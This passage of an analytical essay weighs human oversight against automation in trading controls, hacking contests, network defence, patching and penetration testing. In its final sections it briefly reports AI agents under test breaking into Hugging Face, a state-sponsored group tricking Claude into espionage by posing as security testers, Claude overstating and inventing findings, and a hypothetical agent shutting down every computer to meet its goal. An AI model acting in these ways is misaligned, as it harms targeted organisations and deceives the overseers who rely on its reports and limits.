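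By then the trader had cancelled the orders. The trader had seen on a separate risk screen at 9:07 that the bank had sold far more than it should have, and managed to cancel at 9:10:30 after several attempts. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% in the first five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

| What happened to the $444 billion | Value | Oversight involved |
|---|---|---|
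| Hard blocks cancelled it | $248 billion | Advance limits |
| The trading system refused it because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion | Automatic checks |
| Automatic controls suspended it after selling began | $163 billion | Advance limits |
| It remained free to trade until the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion | Veto |
| The algorithm sold it | $1.4 billion | None that worked in time |

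Fixed limits therefore stopped most of the order by value, but they were too loose to stop all of it. The hard block on each company's shares was set at $2 billion, and London had no hard block on the order as a whole. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order before any of it reached the market, even if the trader ignored every warning. But it would still have allowed a mistaken sale of $3.9 billion, 67 times the intended amount, so the desk would also have needed checks that catch smaller errors.

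Limits also need maintenance. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. The bank raised this threshold from 5% to 15% during the pandemic because markets were volatile, then did not review it for the next two years. On another system, traders changed the maximum size for price quotes about 985 times in just over a year, including 31 increases, without the approval that the bank required.

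Limits can also disappear without the firm noticing. In May 2021, a software bug at Citigroup switched off a check for duplicate orders, and the bank's systems generated more than a million orders for a single share. The bank's monitors missed the problem because the failed check was what would have alerted them, and the exchange spotted it instead.

### Stopping before understanding

The three accidents had different causes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of oversight, but it does show how long people and machines took to act.

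| Accident | Time until the stop | What stopped it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | 13 minutes after the large sale began | Automatic pause | Spread among many traders |
| Knight Capital | About 45 minutes | Staff | More than $460 million |
| Citigroup | About 14 minutes | The trader who made the error | $48 million |

Staff at Knight and Citigroup tried to understand what was happening before stopping it, and the time this took was a bigger problem than slow reflexes. Knight's staff saw the positions at once but spent most of an hour trying to explain them. Citigroup's covering desk saw both the alerts and the falling market but didn't connect them.

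A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and prevents it from sending more, so staff can stop trading first and look for the fault afterwards. But the firm has to allow them to use it when they're unsure. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Suppose a needless stop costs $1 million in lost business, a real fault costs $10 million a minute, and staff need one more minute to be certain. If the chance of a real fault is p, stopping immediately costs an average of (1−p) × $1 million, while waiting costs an average of p × $10 million. Stopping is cheaper whenever p is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. At Knight, an account was far over its limit minutes after the market opened, so staff should have put the chance of a real fault well above 9%.

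Even with a kill switch, Knight would have had to sell whatever it had already bought. A stop can also hurt other traders, as it did when many firms withdrew during the flash crash. Calculations like this one include the firm's own losses but leave out those of other traders.

### The rules on limits and pauses

The main American rule on trading limits predates two of the three accidents. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) uses an example to explain why brokers had to check orders before sending them. A faulty algorithm might send 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to detect the problem, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

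The rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires controls that reject orders over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. Brokers must also review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

This rule was already in force when Knight failed. The firm had reviewed its controls and decided that it complied, but its reviewers had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight settled for $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident had already cost the firm.

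European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 go further in some respects. They require firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. Firms must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. If an algorithm repeats the same strategy more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated person turns it back on. Britain kept similar requirements after leaving the EU, and Citigroup broke them. The two British fines add up to about £61.6 million, based on the FCA's (2024) figures.

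After the flash crash, regulators also wanted more pauses like the one in Chicago. In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" to give markets time to restore order. American exchanges introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose prices move too quickly. They also have longer halts for the whole market. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes four of these halts in March 2020. Each lasted 15 minutes, long enough for people to talk to colleagues and change their plans.

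The World Federation of Exchanges found that the 2020 halts helped relieve pressure on the market, but the federation represents the exchanges that run them. A badly designed halt can add to the pressure if traders rush to sell before it begins. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and abandoned them within a week, after they closed the market early on two of the first four days.

All these rules assume that people are too slow to prevent a burst of bad orders, but the American and European rules rely on people in different ways. The American rule requires software to block bad orders before they reach the market, and leaves people to set and review the limits. The European rules also require the software to alert a person within five seconds of the event. When an algorithm sends orders very quickly, a person can keep the damage from growing, but only an automatic limit can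 keep it small. In the SEC's example, a faulty algorithm would send $30 million of orders in five seconds. If someone then took a minute to understand the alert and press the kill switch, the total would reach $390 million.

The European rules still require human approval when a firm wants to send an order that its limits have blocked. The firm's risk staff must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. The person who typed the order therefore can't approve it alone. Few orders should reach this stage, so the reviewer has time to examine each one.

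## Hacking competitions between people, AI agents and mixed teams

Hacking competitions often set people, AI agents and mixed teams the same task. In the most common kind, capture the flag, organisers set security puzzles on systems built for the contest. Each puzzle hides a string of text, the flag, which teams find and submit for points. Harder puzzles are worth more points. A flag is either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge how good a solution is.

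These contests suit light oversight. A wrong step usually loses a team only the time it took, so a reviewer has little to prevent. Delay matters more, because the contests are timed and organisers often use speed to break ties. By the break-even rule, someone who only approves or rejects an AI agent's steps will nearly always hold it back. A person helps only by contributing something the rule leaves out, such as a better idea. Because mistakes do so little harm, the contests are also a poor guide to work on live systems, where a wrong step could take a hospital's computers offline.

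### Machines alone in 2016, and with a little help in 2017

DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the first large hacking contest for machines in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven machines searched software for flaws, attacked their rivals and repaired their own programs. Human operators could not intervene, Shapira (2026) writes in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*. A machine called Mayhem won after 95 rounds over ten hours. It pulled ahead in round 10, but a system failure later left it with no points in several rounds, according to techyes' *Carnegie Mellon team wins AI security battle royale*. Mayhem's builders couldn't step in and had to hope that its lead would last.

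The machines exploited only 20 of the 82 programs in the 2016 contest. When some of them later played against human teams, they struggled with programs whose purpose a person could easily see. Automation has improved a lot since then. DARPA reports that the systems in its 2025 software-repair contest found 86% of the planted flaws.

This gave Shoshitaishvili, Weissbacher and colleagues, in *Rise of the HaCRS*, the idea of adding a small amount of human help. In 2017 they took Mechanical Phish, their entry in the DARPA contest, and let it send small jobs to people while it ran the search for bugs. A typical job was to use a program in ways that nobody had yet tried. The helpers were 183 online workers, who needed no knowledge of computing, and five computing professionals. The researchers tested 85 programs for eight hours in each arrangement:

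| Who searched for bugs | Programs in which they found one |
|---|---|
| Online workers alone | 0 |
| Online workers and professionals | 1 |
| Machine using only its basic method | 28 |
| Full machine | 36 |
| Basic method with human help | 48 |
| Full machine with human help | 56 |

Workers who found almost nothing by themselves helped the full machine find 20 more bugs. One of the programs was a game of noughts and crosses, in which the machine couldn't win a round. The workers won quickly. The machine then tried variations on what they had typed, and one variation exposed a bug that appeared only after a finished round.

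This is one of the few experiments in which the machine stays the same and the amount of human work varies. But the online workers supplied ideas and didn't approve anything, so it tests human help rather than human checking. The researchers also chose programs that people could operate by typing ordinary text, so the 55% gain is probably larger than it would be for software in general. They paid the workers a total of about $1,100 and expected machines to eventually do this work too.

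### Students directing an AI, and the same AI left alone

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing heavy oversight with light. The researchers, from William & Mary and IBM, held a 24-hour contest on campus with 17 puzzles worth 7,700 points. The puzzles were previously unpublished, so an AI couldn't have learned the answers in training.

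Of the 95 people who competed, 41 joined the study and received a chat assistant that used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The assistant could explain things, write code and suggest commands. A person decided what to ask, ran the commands, pasted the results back into the chat and submitted the flag. This was heavy oversight because every important step went through a person.

The researchers also gave the puzzles to AI agents that chose and carried out their own steps. They combined four agent programs with the three versions of Claude that the students could use, making 12 set-ups. Each set-up had up to three attempts at a puzzle, with a spending limit on each attempt. People gave the agents their task and limits, then did not intervene.

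The best set-up solved 12 of the 17 puzzles, scored 4,900 points and cost about $96 in fees. Only one human team did better, out of 43 by our calculation from the published solve rates.

Tang and colleagues say the agent needed roughly four hours, about a fifth of the human teams' running time. However, their own average times per puzzle add up to nearly 15 hours, so the four-hour figure seems to leave out most of the time the agent spent on puzzles it never solved. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which placed second among the agents, is better evidence of speed. Its average times add up to just under four hours for attempts at all 17 puzzles. It cost about $57 and scored 4,600.

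### Why the people slowed the AI down

Tang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck was the people, who often gave the AI poor instructions and too little information. Participants who had often used AI on security problems succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave it, compared with 27% for those with little experience. Many people pasted in a whole puzzle with an instruction such as "solve this". When that failed, some of the weakest teams repeated the request in the same conversation.

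They also stopped checking the AI's commands. Before the contest, most participants said they would rather understand commands before running them. During it, they typically pasted back a command's output 23 seconds after the AI suggested it, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the AI's suggestions. The person who wrote the puzzles read some of the conversations and thought these users had ended up doing little more than passing commands and output between the AI and the computer.

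That is nearly an extreme case of automation bias. The delay of 23 seconds per command adds up to 38 minutes on a puzzle that takes 100 commands. Some of that is the time the commands take to run, but an agent that runs its own commands avoids the rest.

Still, the students and the agents differed in their tools as well as in oversight. The agents could install tools and use them directly, while the students had a chat window. Tools made a great difference even among the agents, since the four agent programs scored from 900 to 4,900 points with the same version of Claude. We therefore can't tell how much of the students' disadvantage came from their instructions and how much from their tools.

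The headline result is also for the best of 12 set-ups. On average, the set-ups solved 33% of the puzzles and the human teams solved 25%, a much smaller lead. More than half of the competitors weren't in the study and may have used other AI tools or none.

Of the 41 participants, 34 were undergraduates, 17 had never entered a hacking contest, and only three counted as experts. Experts would give better instructions and notice more mistakes, so the study can't show that an AI does worse under an expert's direction. But this is no reason to dismiss the result, because the puzzles were slightly harder than those in most university contests, and all but one of the human teams finished behind the agent. Many organisations will also have junior staff check an AI's work, and junior staff have more in common with these students than with expert hackers.

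The higher-scoring teams began by handing the AI whole puzzles, which quickly won them the easy points, then split the remaining puzzles into smaller tasks and became more involved. Lower-scoring teams handed over more as the contest went on. The researchers didn't assign these strategies, so team skill may explain both the choice of strategy and the score. But it makes sense to save human attention for the puzzles that the AI can't solve alone.

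### Where people did better, and what a few hints achieved

Tang and colleagues report large gaps between people and agents on some types of puzzle, but they get them by adding up the gaps on individual puzzles. Averages give a fairer picture:

| Type of puzzle | Solved by human teams | Solved by agent set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography (secret codes) | 47% | 50% |
| Forensics (recovering evidence from files) | 33% | 44% |
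| Websites | 7% | 21% |
| Reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works) | 20% | 17% |
| Other | 17% | 28% |

People were ahead only in reverse engineering, and a gap of three or four percentage points on three puzzles means little. The gap between people and agents was much larger on some individual puzzles. On one cryptography puzzle, 63% of human teams succeeded but only 33% of the agent set-ups did. On a logic puzzle, 44% of human teams and 92% of the set-ups succeeded. All 12 set-ups failed on two puzzles, although one human team solved each of them.

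The agents did best when they could write a program, run it and read off the answer. They did worse when working with a system that kept changing, and they sometimes repeated a failed idea until their budget ran out. People are often better at noticing when an approach isn't working, so Tang and colleagues recommend "pair hacking", in which the agent works alone and a person occasionally redirects it.

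The developers of the best agent were asked to help it with the five puzzles it had failed. With some human help, the agent solved two more, raising its score from 4,900 to 5,700, which would have won the contest. One was a reverse engineering puzzle that only one human team had solved. The agent had spent its whole budget trying to open a graphical program on a computer with no display. A person told it to study the program's code instead, gave it a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested that it look at more of the code, but the agent did the rest of the work itself.

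This is light oversight, and it resembles the chess experiment in which a weak partner could improve a much stronger one at a few important moments. The moments were easier to recognise here because an agent that keeps making the same mistake is clearly stuck.

Solving two extra puzzles is weak evidence for pair hacking, and the test favored it. The helpers had built the agent and knew which five puzzles it had failed. The agent didn't get another unaided attempt at them, so the extra try could explain some of the improvement. The missing display and the firewall were also faults in the agent's working environment that its developers could have fixed in advance.

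### NeuroGrid and the strongest human teams

In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with far more entrants, including some very good ones. In it, 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams competed on the same 36 puzzles. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams.

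The company calculated that figure by averaging the ratios for each puzzle. If AI-assisted teams were five times as likely to solve one puzzle and equally likely to solve another, the average would be 3, even if hardly anyone solved the first. The figure also includes teams that tried and solved nothing, which were 517 of the human-only teams and 33 of the AI-assisted ones. Among teams that solved at least one puzzle, those with AI solved 27% of the puzzles and those without it 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. Some of the remaining gap may reflect commitment, since anyone who connects an agent to a contest has already put in some work.

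The advantage was smaller among stronger teams, at 2.3 in the top 10% of each group and 1.69 in the top 5%. The AI-assisted teams in the top 5% were about four times as fast on the puzzles they solved, but 5% of 120 is only six teams. The only team to solve all 36 puzzles was human. The best AI-assisted team solved 32, and three were not solved by any AI-assisted team.

Hack The Box describes the AI-assisted teams as having a "human in the loop", but the term covered very different arrangements. One entrant, 0ca (2025, *Neurogrid CTF*), reports coming fifth with an agent that found 38 of the 45 flags (some puzzles had more than one). 0ca calls the human role "purely supervisory". The human started the agents, watched for them to stop, and prompted them to try something new when they gave up.

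Even this entrant's oversight varied. In one phase, 0ca worked more interactively with the AI and solved five puzzles, but abandoned the approach because it was expensive. On the last day, a different agent solved four more, two of them rated hard. 0ca mainly regretted not running several agents on every puzzle from the start, which would have left even less human attention for each one.

NeuroGrid compares teams that had AI with teams that didn't. The company didn't publish results by amount of oversight, so the comparison can't show whether close direction helped or hurt the AI-assisted teams. One result hints, contrary to 0ca's account, that light oversight can hurt. SecurityBrief US reported that the weaker AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than similar human teams and often got stuck in loops, which the company linked partly to limited oversight. Those teams were also less skilled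 with the tools, so oversight may not have been the cause.

In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for corporate security teams, 54 teams had a total of 93 accounts registered to AI agents, according to the company's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had at least one. The company warns that this doesn't prove the agents caused the good results, and Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, suggests that the best teams had already made AI part of their normal work.

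The agents' accounts earned only 4.6% of the points, though people may also have used AI and submitted the flags themselves. The median solution came 13.8 hours into the 2026 contest, down from 26.1 hours in 2024, but the puzzles and entrants had also changed. Hack The Box is right that neither of its contests supports removing human oversight, but neither tested removing it, and the company earns its money by training people.

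### From fast starts to whole contests

Anthropic entered Claude in seven hacking competitions in 2025. The results are dated, but they show how an agent's need for help can change during a contest. In a June competition for technology companies, Claude solved 13 of the 30 puzzles in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. A person overseeing Claude would have had little to add in the first hour but might have raised its score later with a few good ideas.

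In a March contest, the researcher in charge was moving into a new apartment and started Claude 32 minutes late. He then went back to moving while Claude solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. It came 30th of 161 teams, and Anthropic calculates that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time. In another contest, Claude made its slowest progress when a researcher typed in the puzzles and discussed them with it. It sped up once it could use security tools directly, but this changed both its tools and the person's role, as in the study by Tang and colleagues.

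A person could have fixed some of Claude's failures in seconds. In a contest about defending networks, one server played an animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged in. The animation's text filled Claude's working memory. After the software condensed that memory to make room, Claude had no record of what it had been trying to do, and it never managed to log in.

Agents did poorly in harder contests in early 2025. Claude solved no puzzles in two of the most difficult. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that the better of two agents in another contest solved 20 of 62 puzzles and came 859th. But agents improved quickly. 0ca noted that by November the best Claude model solved 86% of a standard set of contest puzzles, up from 20% for the model from ten months earlier.

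That same month, an autonomous system beat a field of human teams in a live contest at Florida State University. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports that the system scored 215 points, while the next two teams scored 205 and 200. Most of the entrants were students who had taken the university's security course. The system's developers present the result as proof that such a win is possible, and they don't claim that the system is better than human experts.

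Mixed teams won two hacking contests in 2026, but the reports do not show how often the people intervened. In July, the first AI entrant to reach the finals of Codegate, a large South Korean contest, came 18th in the general division. Skill in combining several AI models decided who won, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026). In August, a team from the car security company AUTOCRYPT beat 83 others in a car-hacking contest in Las Vegas (Walford, 2026, *AUTOCRYPT Wins 1st Place DEF CON 34 Car Hacking*). Its members used several AI agents and finished every puzzle in 25 of the 50 hours (ThreatCluster, 2026, *AUTOCRYPT Secures First Place at DEF CON 34 Automotive Hacking Competition*).

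The newest models can do more than those contests suggest. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest practice network yet built by Britain's AI Security Institute. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (机器之心, 2026) reports that AI models now often solve more than 80% of the puzzles in standard sets. But in most of these tests the model works alone. The results show that agents need less help than they did in 2025, but not whether a strong human partner would still improve their performance.

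Entrants already seem to be supervising their agents less. In *Skill or Shortcut*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) studied six years of data from Carnegie Mellon University's educational contests. They found that people were solving puzzles much faster, and saw early signs that more entrants were leaving agents to work unsupervised. Some organisers now make unsupervised work part of the contest. According to 안 (2026), in *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*, one task in the finals of a 2026 South Korean government competition required entrants to build agents that could solve security problems by themselves, so the people did their work before the agent started.

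## Defending live computer networks

Mistakes do far more damage on a live network than in a hacking contest, so a check can prevent more of it. Delay can also do more harm, because an intruder may spread to other machines while the defenders decide what to do.

### From break-in to containment

An attack usually begins on one computer, for example after an employee gives away a password. The intruder then tries to reach other machines that hold valuable data or control the rest of the network. Monitoring software may detect unusual activity and raise an alert. An analyst works out whether the alert is genuine, a step called triage, and somebody contains the attack, perhaps by disconnecting the infected machine.

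Most figures for the speed of these steps come from companies that sell protection against fast attacks. CrowdStrike (2026), one of the largest, defines "breakout time" as the time from an intruder's first access to their move onto another machine. It reported that the average in criminal attacks fell to 29 minutes in 2025 and that the fastest was 27 seconds. ReliaQuest (2026), which sells AI agents for security teams, put the average at 34 minutes and the fastest at four minutes. In August, CrowdStrike described criminals who went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

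ReliaQuest also reported that defenders who used AI and automation contained threats in an average of four minutes, compared with 16 hours for those who worked by hand. The 16-hour figure would mean that manual defenders lose nearly every race, but the press release calls it an average in one place and a maximum in another. A year earlier, ReliaQuest had given 6.3 hours for work without automation. Analysts are unlikely to have become two and a half times slower in a year, so the customers or incidents in the sample probably changed. Reading an alert and approving a response also takes far less than 16 hours, so much of that time was probably spent waiting, for instance overnight when no analyst was on duty.

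The wait before a person looks at an alert can matter more than the approval. Suppose an intruder will reach a second machine after 29 minutes. The alert arrives at minute 5, an analyst opens it at minute 20 and spends ten minutes on triage, and a manager takes five more to approve disconnecting the machine. The team disconnects it at minute 35, six minutes too late. Without the manager's approval step, the team would still be a minute late. If the analyst had opened the alert after five minutes instead of 15, the team could have kept that step and contained the intruder with four minutes to spare. If the intruder could reach the second machine in 27 seconds, no arrangement that included a person would be fast enough.

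Google's security business Mandiant reports in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that criminals who specialise in breaking in used to take a median of more than eight hours to hand their access to a second group, which then carried out the main attack. By 2025 the median had fallen to 22 seconds, largely because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Google Cloud (2026) argues that the faster hand-off makes human-speed triage obsolete, but the second group still needs time to do its damage.

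Mandiant's other figures suggest that approval is often a small part of the delay. The intruders it investigated had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, and 122 days in espionage cases. A ten-minute wait for approval makes little difference after two weeks, and better detection would help far more. However, companies tend to call in Mandiant when something has gone badly wrong, so its cases probably include few attacks that defenders stopped within minutes.

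Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) note in *Autonomous Cyber Defence* that attackers sometimes work slowly to avoid detection, and that copying large files takes time. People can therefore still handle some attacks at their own pace. The paper's example of an attack that was too fast is a program Russia released the night before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which deleted the software computers need to start up. Engineers around the world identified and analysed it within hours, but the attackers were already inside the networks, and the program was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later.

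None of these figures comes from a trial that changed only whether a person had to approve the response. They show how little time defenders sometimes have, but not how many attacks they would stop by removing approval.

### Which actions wait for a person

Lohn and colleagues point out that a defensive program loses its speed advantage if it needs approval at every step. But some actions it could take are risky, such as stopping a service that customers are using or permanently wiping an employee's computer. Human defenders rarely have complete freedom to do such things either.

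A common compromise is to let software isolate a laptop on its own but require approval before it shuts down a server. Isolation typically blocks all of the laptop's connections except one for the security team, and doesn't change its files. If the alarm was false, the team reconnects the laptop and one person has lost an hour's work. Shutting down a server may disrupt hundreds of people, and the server may not restart properly.

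In *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 mostly senior security experts from 23 organisations. The experts granted AI less autonomy if a mistake could shut down the whole company than if it would affect one workstation. They also considered whether the action could be reversed. When an attack would be expensive and the response was reversible, they preferred to let the AI act too soon and undo the action later. They were more cautious about medical systems and critical infrastructure.

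These interviews, held between November 2023 and January 2024, recorded what managers preferred, not which policy stopped more attacks. Many of the experts wanted automatic responses but were unsure how much freedom to give the AI, and seven said they didn't trust AI at all.

Reversibility affects the break-even rule by reducing L, the loss from a wrong action. If isolating a laptop costs $50 an hour in lost work and the team corrects mistakes within an hour, L is about $50. At the same rate per person, an hour without a server that 500 people need would cost $25,000. A reviewer who blocks a wrong action therefore saves 500 times as much on the server, although the review may take about the same work.

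Setting limits in advance can reduce some of the remaining risk. A company might let software isolate up to 20 laptops an hour without asking, and require approval for any more. This would stop a faulty program from disconnecting everyone. Lohn and colleagues describe how even a program that works as designed could do this. An agent whose only goal is to keep malicious software off every computer could achieve it by turning them all off.

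Current agents also seem to be better at small, urgent decisions. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the US Army's cyber institute report that defensive agents do well at choosing how to contain an attack or adjusting a firewall under time pressure. The agents struggle with unfamiliar networks and with decisions that depend on context. For example, a huge transfer of files at 3 a.m. could be a theft or a backup that an engineer mentioned at a meeting.

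### Eleven false alarms for every real attack

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a company's network records 10,000 events a day, of which 10 are attacks. The detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events. It therefore raises about 109 alarms a day, of which about 100 are false.

| | Events | Flagged | Not flagged |
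|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless events | 9,990 | about 100 | about 9,890 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 109 | about 9,891 |

Only 9 of the 109 alerts, about 8%, are real. If each alert concerns a different machine and software automatically isolates every flagged machine, it will disconnect about 11 harmless machines for every one that an intruder has entered.

That may still be worthwhile. With the costs above, 11 needless isolations cost about $550 for laptops and $275,000 for servers. If isolating an infected machine immediately instead of after triage prevents an average loss of $20,000, the company should automate isolating laptops but not servers.

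Having people check every alert first has drawbacks too. At ten minutes each, 109 alerts take about 18 hours, more than two analysts can work in an eight-hour day. The analysts would also see 11 false alarms for each real alert, so they could easily get into the habit of dismissing alerts, as Citigroup's trader did with pop-up warnings.

The best way to improve this detector is to make it flag fewer harmless events. If it caught all 10 attacks but still flagged 1% of harmless events, there would be 10 false alarms for each real one. If it still caught 90% of attacks but flagged only 0.1% of harmless events, there would be about one false alarm for each real one. A second check can also reduce false alarms, for example by having an AI agent examine each alert before software isolates the machine.

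Real security companies filter far more heavily than this. CrowdStrike's threat hunters receive more than 14 million leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds*. That is roughly one notification for every 142,000 leads. Leads arrive at an average of 162 a second, so software must dismiss nearly all of them before a person sees them.

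Dismissing a lead is also an action, and a wrong dismissal leaves an intruder in the network. A machine has already filtered the cases a security team sees, so a team that approves every isolation by hand may overestimate how heavy its oversight is.

### Machines that find and repair flaws

Defenders can also use machines to repair flaws before intruders exploit them. DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, systems built by seven teams searched 54 million lines of code for planted flaws and wrote patches. The systems were fully autonomous, according to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest.

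DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43 (68%). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. These results use DARPA's corrected count of planted flaws, which was originally 70. A company that used only one of the systems should expect weaker results.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 were for software in the programming language Java. The systems patched none of the six real flaws in C, an older language used for much basic software.

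DARPA's figure of about $152 per successful task understates what the patches cost, because successful tasks also included demonstrations that a flaw existed and assessments of bug reports. The teams spent about $359,000 on computing in the final, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. The second figure is high partly because seven teams were working on the same flaws and the money also paid for all their other work.

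No team in the contest had a person check its patches, so its results are no evidence of what a check would have added. An hour of review per patch would have raised the average time from 45 minutes to an hour and 45 minutes. That delay would hurt a team in a race for points, but for most software it would matter much less than avoiding a patch that breaks something. No customers were using the contest's copies of the software, so a bad patch could not do that kind of damage.

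### AI agents and professional testers

Companies also pay professionals to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten of these testers and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, and ran two versions of it. They scored participants on how serious their discoveries were and how much skill the discoveries required.

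| Tester | Place out of 15 | Reports | Valid reports | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, several AI models | 2 | 11 | 9 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, one AI model | 7 | 11 | 6 | $18 |

The version of the agent that beat nine of the ten professionals cost almost as much as a typical professional. The cheaper version beat five, but nearly half its reports were wrong. Across the study, 14 of the agents' 41 reports were invalid, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71.

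One false alarm arose because ARTEMIS tried a default password and the website returned a code that normally means success. The site had rejected the password and sent ARTEMIS back to the login page, which anyone looking at the screen would have seen. But working without a screen sometimes helped. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that modern browsers could not open and the professionals had given up on.

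Checking false alarms uses up much of the money that agents save. In ten hours, the cheap version of ARTEMIS cost about $182 and made six valid reports, or $30 each. The professionals averaged 6.9 valid reports, or $87 each at $60 an hour. If someone on the same pay spent an hour checking each report, including the wrong ones, the cost per valid report would rise to about $140 for the cheap agent and $149 for the professionals.

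The study included ten professionals and ran each agent once, so the sample was too small for statistical tests. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes. The study also compared agents with people rather than heavy oversight with light oversight. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times and could stop them. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved some actions that its defences would otherwise have blocked.

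No agent in this study left the permitted network. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluation group METR (August 2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### How one group of spies used approval

Attackers also have to decide how closely to supervise their machines. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Its members tricked Claude into helping by pretending to work for security firms that were testing defences.

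Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, at times making several requests a second. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign, according to Anthropic. They approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems, and the final choice of data to take.

These approvals took little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes, or about 1% to 14% of the total time, reviewing the results and approving the attack. The spies approved a few important steps, checked almost none of the thousands of smaller ones, and still worked faster than a human team could.

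The attackers also had good reason to check Claude's work, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic regards such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though it was describing the Claude of 2025. Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, since it sells Claude to defenders. It could see only the attackers' use of Claude, so its account of what the people did is partly inference.

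Attackers can usually get by with less checking than defenders because, when either side's program crashes the defender's server, the defender bears most of the loss. A crash may still give the attacker away. Dotterrer and colleagues add that one person can launch an automated attack with little equipment, while an organisation must test an automated defence, connect it to existing systems and coordinate the people who run those systems.

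### When a quick fix causes the damage

On 19 July 2024, a CrowdStrike security update caused one of the largest computer failures in history. The update sent new threat-detection instructions to Windows computers around the world. A fault in the instructions made the computers crash, and Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike used an automatic program to check such updates, but a bug in that program let the faulty one through.

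CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. Many couldn't start up properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. No AI agent was involved, but the accident shows what can happen when a company applies a change everywhere at once and can't easily reverse it.

CrowdStrike sent these instructions quickly so that customers could recognise new attacks. It could have sent them to 1% of computers first and waited an hour. If the fault had crashed the same proportion of that group, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have waited an hour longer for protection. Software can enforce this kind of advance limit by halting the release if the first computers stop responding. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for these updates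 after the accident.

In November 2026, a series of outages again drew attention to hurried changes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). The aviation failure stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours.

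The NSA outage has the clearest link to patching. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations rushed to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency itself said its internal network had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance.

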